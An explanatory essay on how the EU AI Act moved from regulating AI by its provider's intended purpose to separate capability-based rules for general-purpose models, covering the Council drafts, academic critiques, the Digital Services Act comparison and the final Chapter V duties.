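# General-purpose AI and the "intended purpose" test in the EU AI Act

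## How the AI Act tied risk to intended purpose, 2021 to 2022

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few AI practices, sets strict requirements for a longer list of risky uses, and leaves most other AI alone. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021. The EU published the final version in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and the last rules for high-risk systems will apply from August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

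The AI Act's original design rested on the idea that the risk of an AI system depends on the use its maker intends for it. That works well enough for a program that marks exams or looks for tumours in scans, but much less well for a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which can write a poem or screen job applicants and whose maker built it for neither in particular. In February 2023 the legal scholar Natali Helberger and the communication scholar Nicholas Diakopoulos argued that the design could not work for such systems. EU governments were already trying to word the Act to get around this intended-purpose problem in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

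### The 2021 proposal

The European Commission's stated aim in its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) was to address the risks of "specific uses of AI", which it divided into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The proposal would ban uses with unacceptable risk, such as certain ways for public authorities to score people's trustworthiness. Limited-risk uses would require openness, so that people talking to a chatbot know it is a machine. Minimal-risk uses would carry no binding duties, only encouragement to sign up to voluntary codes. Most of the proposed requirements applied to high-risk uses.

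*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), published soon after the proposal, described two ways a system could be classed as high-risk. First, it could be a product, or the safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws already covered, such as a toy, lift or medical device. Second, its use could appear in Annex III, which listed uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democracy. The Commission could later add uses within these areas, unless the European Parliament or the member states vetoed them, but it could not add new areas.

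Nearly all the duties for high-risk systems fell on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A smaller set fell on the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system professionally. The 2021 and 2022 drafts use the confusing term "user" for the deployer, which excludes somebody chatting with a bot at home.

A system's risk classification then depends on what the provider intends. Article 3(12) defined intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of that use. The evidence for it is the provider's own instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation, so the provider has a good deal of control over the classification. A capability that the provider never mentions is not part of the intended purpose, even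 if it is obvious to anyone who tries the product.

The notion of intended purpose came from EU product-safety law, according to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI’s intended purpose could define companies’ EU regulatory burden*. Smuha calls the Act "a product safety legislation at heart" in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius traced much of the wording to a 2008 EU decision that served as a template for later product laws. Under such laws, a manufacturer checks its own product against the legal requirements, puts a CE mark on it, and may then sell it anywhere in the EU. No public authority has to approve the product first, as one does with a medicine. The 2008 decision left the check to the manufacturer because it has "detailed knowledge of the design and production process". The Commission proposed the same kind of self-assessment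 for most of Annex III.

There is a decent case for regulating AI according to its use. The same face-matching software can unlock a phone or pick a suspect out of a crowd, and it would be odd to regulate both uses alike. A law based on technique or capability would cover many harmless products.

### What intended purpose had to do

The proposal used a system's intended purpose to decide whether the system was high-risk and, if it was, to judge whether it met the requirements for high-risk systems. The second use is easier to overlook, but it causes at least as much trouble for general-purpose AI.

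If a company sells employers a tool for ranking CVs and advertises it for that use, the tool is high-risk because Annex III lists employment. A reader can establish this from the company's sales material without examining the software.

The company relies on the same statement of purpose to meet each requirement. It must run a documented risk management system and keep it up to date over the tool's lifetime. Because it knows what the tool is for, it can write down what may go wrong, such as low rankings for applicants who took years off to raise children. Its data must be relevant, representative and, in the proposal's words, "free of errors and complete", though Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that the data had to meet these standards only "sufficiently" and "in view of the intended purpose of the system". The data must therefore represent the people who apply for the jobs the company's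 customers advertise. If those customers are German hospitals hiring nurses, the company can tell that a data set of American software engineers does not meet the requirement.

Accuracy likewise means accuracy at ranking applicants, which the company can test on old vacancies. The member states later kept this link to purpose. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including quality of service requirements* summarises their version as requiring providers to test that a high-risk system "performs consistently with its intended purpose". The company's instructions to the employer must state how accurate the tool is and when it becomes risky to use. Then the company signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and enters the tool in an EU database.

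Suppose instead that a personnel manager pastes two hundred CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten. The provider advertises it as an assistant for writing, research and coding, and does not mention hiring in its documents. The stakes for the applicants are the same as before, and the ranking may well be worse, since nobody tuned or tested the chatbot for hiring. But because the provider did not intend it for hiring, the chatbot is not high-risk under the sorting rule.

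Adding "chatbots" to Annex III would have classified them as high-risk, but lawmakers would also have had to rewrite the requirements, because a provider with no stated use for its chatbot could not judge whether it met them. The provider could not say what data would be representative, since good data for ranking German nurses are not good data for marking French exams or assessing asylum claims in Greece. It also could not give a single accuracy figure in the instructions.

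The proposal had one provision for uses that the provider did not intend. It required providers of high-risk systems to take reasonably foreseeable misuse into account in risk management. Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that one can expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. An employer ranking CVs with a chatbot is highly foreseeable misuse. But the duty bound only providers whose systems were already high-risk, such as the maker of the CV tool, so it could not make the chatbot high-risk.

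### Early criticism of the product-safety model

Smuha points out that the Commission's draft did not deal with general-purpose models. Within months, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw a gap in the draft's ban on manipulative AI. The ban covered systems that their makers "intended" to distort behaviour, but "few vendors would admit to such intention". A vendor could sell a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it for manipulation. They compared this to stalkerware, spying software that its makers pass off as a way to keep track of one's children.

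That argument was about the bans, and it assumed a vendor in bad faith. The chatbot case is more awkward for the law because a provider that honestly has no view on how people will use its product falls outside Annex III just as surely as one that hides its real market.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also described a case in which one company's system classifies people, by emotion for example, and another company further down the chain uses the classification to cause harm. They thought the draft did not satisfactorily settle which company the prohibition would apply to. The same split weakens the case for self-assessment, which makes sense when one company knows both how the product works and what it is for. The maker of the CV tool knows both. With the chatbot, the provider knows the design and the employer knows the use, so neither can do the assessment alone.

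They still thought the risk levels made sense. Boine and Rolnick (2023) were blunter about how general-purpose systems fit a law so reliant on intended purpose. They subtitled their paper, *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, "trying to fit a square peg ...".

### The Council's drafts, November 2021 to October 2022

After the Commission proposes a law, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, each amend it and then negotiate. The Council's presidency rotates among member states every six months, and the country holding it writes the compromise texts. Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic each drafted provisions on general-purpose AI during their presidencies.

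Slovenia's compromise text of 29 November 2021, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added an Article 52a. Its covering note explained that general-purpose AI systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so selling or using one would not by itself trigger any duty under the law. Anyone who used a general-purpose system for a purpose that the law covered, or built it into another system with such a purpose, became the provider of the resulting system and took on a provider's duties. It made no difference whether the general-purpose system was open source.

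Under this text, the employer with two hundred CVs becomes a provider. The rule has some elegance, since it puts the duty on the one party that has a purpose, but the employer looks unable to meet the requirements. It would have to vouch for training data it has never seen and document a model it did not build. To help it, a recital in the law's explanatory preamble provided that providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate "as appropriate".

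Not everyone who raised the objection wanted more regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cites a warning by ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI, that leaving general-purpose systems out of the law could stifle innovation. Article 52a could have this effect because a small firm that built a hiring product on another company's large model would carry almost all of the legal burden, rather than the company that trained the model.

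France, by contrast, included general-purpose systems. Member states discussed its text on 17 May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The text defined these systems as "designed to perform" tasks such as image and speech recognition. The Future of Life Institute (2022) proposed a similar list of tasks but wrote "able to perform". The difference matters because an outsider can test what a system is able to do, whereas what it was designed to do depends on what the provider intended.

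The Czech presidency kept general-purpose systems in the draft Act but changed how the requirements would apply to them. Earlier wording had applied selected high-risk requirements directly. Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022) reported that the wording from September 2022 instead required the Commission to work out in later legislation how the requirements should apply. The Czech text of 19 October, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), also added fines for providers of general-purpose systems that broke the new rules. The previous version had omitted these fines by oversight.

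### Articles 4a to 4c

The member states unanimously adopted their common position, known as the general approach, on 6 December 2022, according to a later negotiating note from the Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). *Comment on the Council’s General Approach* (2022), by the German industry association Bitkom, reproduces the articles on general-purpose AI with the association's suggested edits marked.

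Under Article 4a, general-purpose AI systems had to comply only with Article 4b and some general provisions, such as the bans and the transparency duties. This applied whether the provider supplied a finished system or a pre-trained model, and whether or not the customer would fine-tune the model (train it further for its own needs).

Article 4b applied to general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems" or as components of them. This replaced intended purpose with possible use as the test. A chatbot was covered because it could be used to rank CVs. Nearly every capable language model was presumably covered too, since it is hard to think of one that could not rank a CV or mark an essay.

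These systems would have to meet the ordinary high-risk requirements only once a Commission implementing act applied. An implementing act is a set of detailed rules that the Commission passes under the supervision of a committee of member-state representatives. The Commission would have 18 months from the law's entry into force to adopt this one, which would "specify and adapt" the requirements for general-purpose AI in the light of technical feasibility, the AI value chain, and developments in the market and the technology. After that, the provider would have to assess its own system, keep the technical documentation for ten years, monitor the system after sale, and give companies that built high-risk products on it the information they needed, with protection for trade secrets.

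Under paragraph 6 of Article 4b, references to the intended purpose in the requirements were to be read as references to "possible use" as a high-risk system. The drafting was neat, but an engineer could do very little with it. The chatbot's provider would need data representative of job applicants, exam candidates, people claiming benefits, and everyone else covered by the Annex III uses a chatbot could conceivably have. The implementing act might have narrowed this to something feasible, since "specify and adapt" left room for that, but in that case the Council had left the Commission to work out which uses a general-purpose system should be assessed against.

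Article 4c exempted providers from the duties in Article 4b if they had explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or in other information that came with the system. The chatbot's provider could therefore avoid those duties by writing that nobody may use the chatbot for hiring or anything else on the high-risk list. The exclusion had to cover every high-risk use, so a provider hoping to sell to even one personnel department could not rely on it.

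The exclusion had to be "made in good faith", and it did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that detected or heard about misuse also had to take necessary and proportionate measures to prevent more of it, taking into account its scale and seriousness.

The opt-out depended on whether a provider had "sufficient reasons", but the article gave no test for this. On a strict reading, the provider of any popular chatbot would have such reasons from the first day, because some employer will paste CVs into it. The opt-out would then be closed to the providers most likely to want it. A looser reading would require evidence of actual misuse, so a sentence in the terms of service would be enough until somebody complained. Bitkom proposed an edit in the industry's favour, under which an exclusion would fail only where the company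 was "promoting" the system for high-risk uses. It also wanted companies to be able to keep a general exclusion while permitting a particular customer, in writing, to take on a high-risk use and the legal duties that came with it. Bitkom opposed covering general-purpose AI at all, arguing that this undermined the risk-based approach, and it objected to leaving such a central question to implementing acts.

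The same uncertainty has persisted since Article 4c was dropped. The Council adopted the article six days after ChatGPT opened to the public, and Helberger and Diakopoulos criticised its opt-out in a February 2023 essay. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas reads the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines as again requiring a real exclusion of high-risk uses.

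## The argument of Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2023

In *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) argued that chatbots would not fit into the existing high-risk class and needed a class of their own. The essay appeared in *Internet Policy Review* on 16 February 2023, eleven weeks after ChatGPT's release. It criticised the Council's draft, which tried to fit chatbots into the high-risk class. Members of the European Parliament had reportedly just proposed a similar approach, adding deepfakes and AI-generated text that readers could mistake for human writing to the high-risk list.

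### The argument in steps

The essay is short and informal, but its argument comes down to this:

1. Under the AI Act, a system's risk class, and with it the provider's duties, depends on the use the provider intends.
2. Generative AI systems have no specific context or conditions of use.
3. Anyone with ordinary communication skills can use them, so people do so on an unprecedented scale and for very many ends.
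4. It is therefore the user who decides whether a generative system ends up in a high-risk area. The law can start the duties when a high-risk use begins, or it can count every high-risk use that is possible.
5. Duties that start with a high-risk use come too late, because flaws in the data or the model have already spread to many applications.
6. If every possible high-risk use counts, all generative AI is high-risk, and there is a serious danger of over-regulation.
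7. With so many uses and users, nobody can predict the risks, so a fixed list such as Annex III will miss some.
8. Instructions and contracts between providers and users end up defining the purpose, and the Act sets no standard for the fairness of those terms.
9. The Act's risk-based approach therefore does not suit general-purpose AI, which needs a risk category and duties of its own.

Helberger and Diakopoulos themselves put forward two premises, the lack of a specific context and the scale of use. Their argument depends mostly on the dilemma about when duties should start.

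A language model may learn from its training text to rate women lower for engineering jobs. If legal duties begin only with a high-risk use, the provider has no duty to look for this bias before release, although it is best placed to find it. By the time an employer uses the model to assess CVs and takes on duties, a recruitment firm and a university may have built products on the same model. Helberger and Diakopoulos wanted providers to think about safety from the outset, "starting with the difficult question of data quality".

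Helberger and Diakopoulos gave the danger of over-regulation a single sentence. *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023), from the same months, contains the argument they left out. Risk management for a general-purpose model would have to deal with every conceivable high-risk use, and Hacker and his co-authors thought it unrealistic to expect this of ChatGPT's developers.

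*The Dark Side of ChatGPT* (2023) presents much the same dilemma. Labelling large language models high-risk might hold back AI development in the EU, but treating them as ordinary chatbots would only require providers to disclose that a machine is answering. Disclosure does little about invented answers, because knowing that a machine is answering doesn't help people tell which answers are false.

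Helberger and Diakopoulos overstate how unpredictable the risks are. They called prediction "simply impossible" but named half a dozen risks themselves, including factual mistakes, over-reliance on ChatGPT's legal advice, cheap disinformation, and regulators with more cases than they can handle. Their argument needs only the weaker claim that no list of risks made in 2023 would be complete, which is hard to dispute. Parliament's suggestion supports this claim, because it treated inauthentic content as the main danger and left out most of the others.

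### A general-risk category and extraction fairness

Their main proposal was a general-risk category for general-purpose AI. The Act already gave chatbots and deepfakes their own small set of transparency duties outside the high-risk class. The new category would likewise carry duties suited to the technology. Helberger and Diakopoulos did not draft these duties, but they gave one example, which concerned training data.

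The draft's data rules dealt with completeness, accuracy and bias, but a data set can meet all three standards even if its owner took all of it without asking. Helberger and Diakopoulos thought that generative AI raised a broader question, which they called extraction fairness: whether a company may exploit other people's work and data on a large scale without their knowledge or authorisation, and without acknowledging or paying them. They put ChatGPT's training text at 300 billion words, including personal data, news reports and literature.

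Extraction fairness fits the rest of the argument somewhat awkwardly. Any wrong in the extraction happens before anybody uses the system, so it does not depend on what the system is used for. That is a good reason not to leave the matter to a law that classifies systems by use. But a company can also scrape the web to train a system with one narrow purpose, so the concern is not limited to general-purpose AI.

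### Scrutiny of contract terms

Providers were already writing their own risk rules in 2023. OpenAI listed "greater risk" uses, including healthcare, therapy, coaching, finance and news, and imposed extra obligations on customers in those fields. Some of these uses were outside the Act's high-risk list. The terms for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, prohibited far more than the Act did, including defamation, harassment and medical advice.

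Helberger and Diakopoulos thought such contract terms useful but worried about private ordering, in which companies set by contract the rules otherwise set by public law. The provider knows more about the system than the customer does, usually has more bargaining power, and has a legal incentive to push liability onto the weaker party. An employer may need information about training data to meet its own duties, and whether it gets any depends on the contract. They therefore proposed that regulators scrutinise the fairness, quality and adequacy of contract terms and instructions.

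Open Future's *Helberger and Diakopoulos on the AI Act and ChatGPT* (2023) is more hopeful about private terms. It raises the possibility that RAIL licences, which restrict how an AI model may be used, could work alongside regulation. The two positions are compatible, because a regulator can review contract terms only if companies have written them.

### Monitoring on the model of the Digital Services Act

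The third proposal was to make providers of "very large generative AI models" regularly monitor and mitigate systemic risks. Helberger and Diakopoulos took the idea from Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms and other intermediaries. Article 34 applies to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

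Under Article 34, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), these companies must assess any systemic risks that stem from the design or functioning of their service, or from the way people use it. They must do so at least once a year, and also before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The full text, as published by the Council of the European Union, names four groups of risk:

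- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The company has to consider how its algorithms, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and data practices affect these risks, and whether anyone is deliberately manipulating the service. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found. Under Article 37, the company pays for an independent audit every year. If the auditor's opinion is not "positive", the company has a month to set out how it will follow the recommendations or justify not following them.

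These duties depend on the size of the service, not on its intended purpose, and the company must look for harm from any use, whether or not it had that use in mind. This approach has a clear appeal for a product like ChatGPT. Size is harder to measure for a model that other firms have built into many products, because the model has no user count of its own, and Helberger and Diakopoulos did not say what would make a model "very large".

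The results on platforms have been mixed so far. Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first risk assessments and audits in late 2024, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), which welcomes them as an important step towards transparency. The European Board for Digital Services, the body of national regulators that oversees the law with the Commission, must publish a yearly overview of the main risks and ways to reduce them. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the Board's first overview as largely a descriptive compilation. Open-ended monitoring avoids the need to predict risks in advance, but someone still has to judge whether a company's account of its own risks is sound.

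ChatGPT has since come under Article 34. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large online search engine, so OpenAI must assess and mitigate systemic risks from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people use ChatGPT as a chat interface that does not necessarily search the web, and that it is unsettled whether the duties cover that part. They see a case for treating the chat function as one of the "related systems" that Article 34 mentions. If the Commission disagrees, OpenAI might have to assess how ChatGPT picks its news sources but not how it ranks CVs.

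### Is a broad purpose still a purpose?

One could reply to Helberger and Diakopoulos that ChatGPT does have an intended purpose, though a very broad one. OpenAI built it to answer questions and produce text on request. Even the Council's definition of a general-purpose AI system referred to the "generally applicable functions" that the provider intends it to perform, such as translation and question answering.

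Helberger and Diakopoulos overstate their case when they write that generative systems have "no intended purpose". They also make a more careful claim, that nobody builds these systems for a specific context or conditions of use. This claim matches the Act's definition of intended purpose, which includes "the specific context and conditions of use".

But a broad purpose does little to separate high-risk systems from the rest. If "helping with research and writing" includes ranking job applicants, then the chatbot is high-risk, and so is nearly every other chatbot. If a purpose has to name a context before Annex III applies, the chatbot is never high-risk, however many employers use it, so the dilemma remains. The provider also cannot tell from a broad purpose which data would be representative or what accuracy to measure. The reply is stronger when a provider's purpose is more specific than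 it claims. If a company's terms describe its product as a general assistant, but its advertising shows a recruiter using it to sort applications, a regulator can identify a specific purpose from the advertising.

A narrow stated purpose can be just as unreliable. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on the language model GPT-3. Players found that with the right prompts they could use all of GPT-3's capabilities inside the game, so a product with one stated purpose was in practice a general-purpose system.

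Uuk and his co-authors wanted a test that looked at what a system can do. They considered four:

- **Quantity** counts the distinct tasks a system can perform. Somebody must first decide what a distinct task is. One American catalogue of occupations has 19,500 task statements, and it treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as different tasks.
- **Performance** asks how well the system does the tasks. A crude autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, but it would do so badly. Regulators would have to agree on benchmarks and pass marks.
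- **Adaptability** asks how easily the system takes on new tasks, for example from a handful of examples in the prompt. A face recognition system cannot do this. Some systems without a fixed purpose cannot do it for every kind of task either.
- **Emergence** asks whether abilities appear as a model grows that smaller versions lacked. It is good evidence of generality when observers find it, but its absence proves little, and nobody can reliably spot it in advance.

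Helberger and Diakopoulos recommended counting a system as general-purpose if it passed an agreed threshold on any of the four tests, though they thought the tests worked best together. They also warned that developers might deliberately keep a system below a threshold to escape the rules.

Any general-risk category needs a boundary of this kind, and Helberger and Diakopoulos did not supply one. The omission matters because Uuk and colleagues thought the Council's definition might be loose enough to include simple linear regression, a statistical method that fits a straight line to data. They cite a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under that definition, and another 13% were unsure. A special regime that covered about half of Europe's start-ups would recreate the problem of over-regulation.

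### The opt-out and the incentive to build safely

Helberger and Diakopoulos claimed that the opt-out in Article 4c of the draft left providers with incentives "potentially close to zero" to make their systems safe from the start. They did not discuss the opt-out's good-faith condition.

That condition considerably weakens the charge if regulators apply it strictly. Hacker and colleagues expected it to disqualify most providers from the opt-out, because a provider of such a versatile model can hardly claim not to foresee misuse. They did not find this reassuring, since those providers would then face duties that were nearly impossible to meet. If regulators apply the condition loosely, Helberger and Diakopoulos would be right about the incentives. Their fear about the badly drafted clause was therefore reasonable, but they had not shown that it had the effect they feared.

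The opt-out also matters to Helberger and Diakopoulos's claim that duties come too late. They based that claim on one possible interpretation of the words "may be used as high risk AI systems" in Article 4b, under which duties would start only once a system was actually put to a high-risk use. This interpretation looks strained, since the article required only that such use be possible. But if the opt-out were lax, a provider could avoid the duties altogether. Only the professional user's duties would then remain, and Helberger and Diakopoulos found it "entirely unclear" what those were.

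Providers had some incentives from outside the AI Act. Lennett notes in *Can Europe's Laws Keep Up with AI's New Arms Race?* (2023) that Italy used the EU's data protection law to make OpenAI change ChatGPT, for instance by letting people object to the use of their data for training. So regulators could act without a general-risk category, although Italy did so only after millions of people were using ChatGPT.

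### Dividing duties along the supply chain

The dilemma assumes that all of the law's duties start at the same time. Lawmakers could instead split them, so that some bind the developer before release and others wait until somebody picks a high-risk use.

Hacker, Engel and Mauer proposed a split of this sort. They distinguished developers, who pre-train a model; deployers, who fine-tune it for a particular use; users, who generate the output; and recipients, such as consumers who see an AI-generated advertisement. A company that deploys or uses a model to score CVs would take on the high-risk duties for that purpose. The developer generally would not. The main exception is that it would have to follow non-discrimination rules, including a version of the Act's data requirements, because bias is best stopped when training data is collected and selected. Developers would also publish performance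 figures and report any problems with harmful speech they found during pre-training.

They compared models to screws and bolts, generic parts used in many kinds of products. A bolt's maker does not certify the aircraft it goes into. But language models are harder to check than bolts. An aircraft builder can test a bolt against a specification, whereas an employer has no comparable way to check what a model has learned about nurses or engineers. Hacker and his co-authors recognised this difficulty and wanted the law to make developers and deployers cooperate. They suggested borrowing from pre-trial discovery in the United States, in which parties to a lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence, to balance a deployer's need for information against a developer's trade secrets.

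A division of duties does not address harm that involves no high-risk use, such as a flood of fake news from anonymous users. Hacker and colleagues warned that the Digital Services Act did not cover generative models, and they wanted to extend parts of it to these models: a procedure for reporting harmful output, priority for reports from trusted organisations, and comprehensive audits. They also wanted content to be moderated as the model generates it, because removing it afterwards may be too late.

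Both proposals would give developers duties about training data, and both borrow from the Digital Services Act, but they differ over how much else the developer should answer for. The broader monitoring duty proposed by Helberger and Diakopoulos has the advantage of covering invented facts and leaked personal data, which a bias rule would not cover and which the developer is also best placed to prevent. Their proposal does less for the employer with the CVs, who would get a fairer contract but no clear list of duties.

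The dilemma is a reason not to treat general-purpose AI systems as ordinary high-risk products, with all the duties that involves, or to leave them alone until somebody uses them for a purpose such as hiring. It does not prove that they need their own risk category, because duties can be divided. Lawmakers took up the idea of dividing duties during 2023. A later note from the Council of the European Union describes the Council's Article 4b and a rival article from Parliament as attempts to distribute responsibilities along the AI value chain "more fairly".

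## Separate rules for general-purpose models, 2023 to 2026

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the AI Act now regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for models. Parliament and the Council added them in 2023, after three large member states had argued against making them binding.

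### The negotiations of 2023

Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. Article 28b of that position covered foundation models, the usual term at the time for large models that a developer trains on broad data and other companies adapt to many tasks. Before releasing one, the provider would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have to check its data sources for bias, test the model throughout development, and write documentation that companies building on the model could use. Providers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

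Parliament was mainly worried that companies building on somebody else's model had too little control over it to fairly bear all the duties. A recruitment firm that builds a CV tool on such a model, for example, cannot change how the developer trained it and has little power to demand information. Parliament also stated in the preamble that the new duties did not make foundation models high-risk systems. The Council's Article 4b, by contrast, would have applied the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI in some adapted form.

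France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper in November 2023, arguing that the Act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself, because the risks came from how people used it. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models. Developers would follow a code of conduct and publish model cards, short documents that describe what a model can do, where it fails and how the developer tested it. Breaking the code would carry no penalties at first. France and Germany also had young AI companies to consider, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, which had far less money than OpenAI or Google and would have found compliance costs harder to bear.

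The three governments were defending the principle behind the 2021 proposal, which still had some merit because a model affects job applicants only when someone uses it to rank them. But the recruitment firm would have learned from a model card only about biases the developer already knew of. The developer would have had no enforceable duty to look for other biases or to fix any. Parliament's negotiators refused to leave the most powerful models to voluntary commitments.

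Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 9 December. All providers of general-purpose models would have fairly light duties, mostly to document and disclose, and providers of the most capable models would also have to assess and reduce risks. Both sets of duties would be binding and backed by fines, as Parliament had wanted. The three governments got a narrow upper tier for the most capable models and a large role for codes of practice. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May.

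### Which models the Act covers

The rules in Chapter V of the Act apply to general-purpose AI models, such as the language model behind a chatbot, and not to the chatbot itself. Article 3(63), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different systems, regardless of how the provider sells it. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before release.

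This is a test of what the model can do, whereas the Council's 2022 definition had still referred to the provider's intentions.

"Competently" and "wide range" are open to argument, so the Commission adopted guidelines on 18 July 2025 (DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) quotes their test, which requires that the developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations to train the model and that the model can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The test is only indicative, and a model that can do little besides sing would still fall outside the definition. The compute threshold removes the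 worry of Uuk and colleagues that the law might cover linear regression, which needs only a tiny fraction of that computation.

### Duties for every model provider

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four things that the provider of any general-purpose model must do:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and give it to the authorities on request;
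- give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect works whose owners have reserved their rights against text and data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

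Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless the model has systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary.

These duties help the recruitment firm more than the employer with two hundred CVs. The model's provider owes the firm information because the firm is building a system. If the firm thinks the provider has broken the rules, it can complain to the Commission, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. The employer has no such claim because it is only pasting CVs into a chatbot, not building a system.

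The final text is weaker on bias than Article 28b. The technical documentation has to describe any methods the provider uses to detect bias in its data, but Article 53 does not require the data to meet a standard. Hacker and colleagues had wanted developers to be responsible for bias in their data.

### Systemic risk

Providers of the most advanced models have further duties. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. That is a hundred times the figure in the Commission's test for a general-purpose model. The provider can argue that its model is an exception.

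The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters, meaning the adjustable values that a model learns in training;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of computation, or stand-ins for it such as cost and energy use;
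- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- its results on benchmarks, its ability to learn new tasks, its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

Training computation is a crude measure because it only roughly predicts what a model can do. Better training methods can make a smaller model dangerous, while cheaper computing brings unremarkable models above the threshold. Lawmakers expected this, so Article 51 requires the European Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary. The Commission says it could change the figure or add other thresholds. The 2026 amendment to the Act, which the Council of the European Union says it approved on 29 June, left the figure at 10²⁵. Computation is still a practical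 measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what customers will do with the model.

Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. A systemic risk here is one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. The effect can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

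None of these rules depends on an intended purpose. A model falls under Chapter V because of the range of tasks it can perform, and it enters the upper tier because of its training computation or measured capability. The copyright duties concern the material used to train the model, and the risk assessment covers any use that could cause systemic harm, whether or not the provider intended that use. The technical documentation must list the tasks that the provider intends the model to perform, but writing "generating text" there does not change the provider's duties.

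### The Code of Practice and enforcement

The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published that July, details how providers can meet them, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the code's legal value is limited because only a harmonised standard creates a presumption that a provider complies. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models.

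For the first year, the Commission could talk to providers but could not penalise them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks, fine it up to 3% of its global annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Most of the relevant providers have signed the code, according to the same page.

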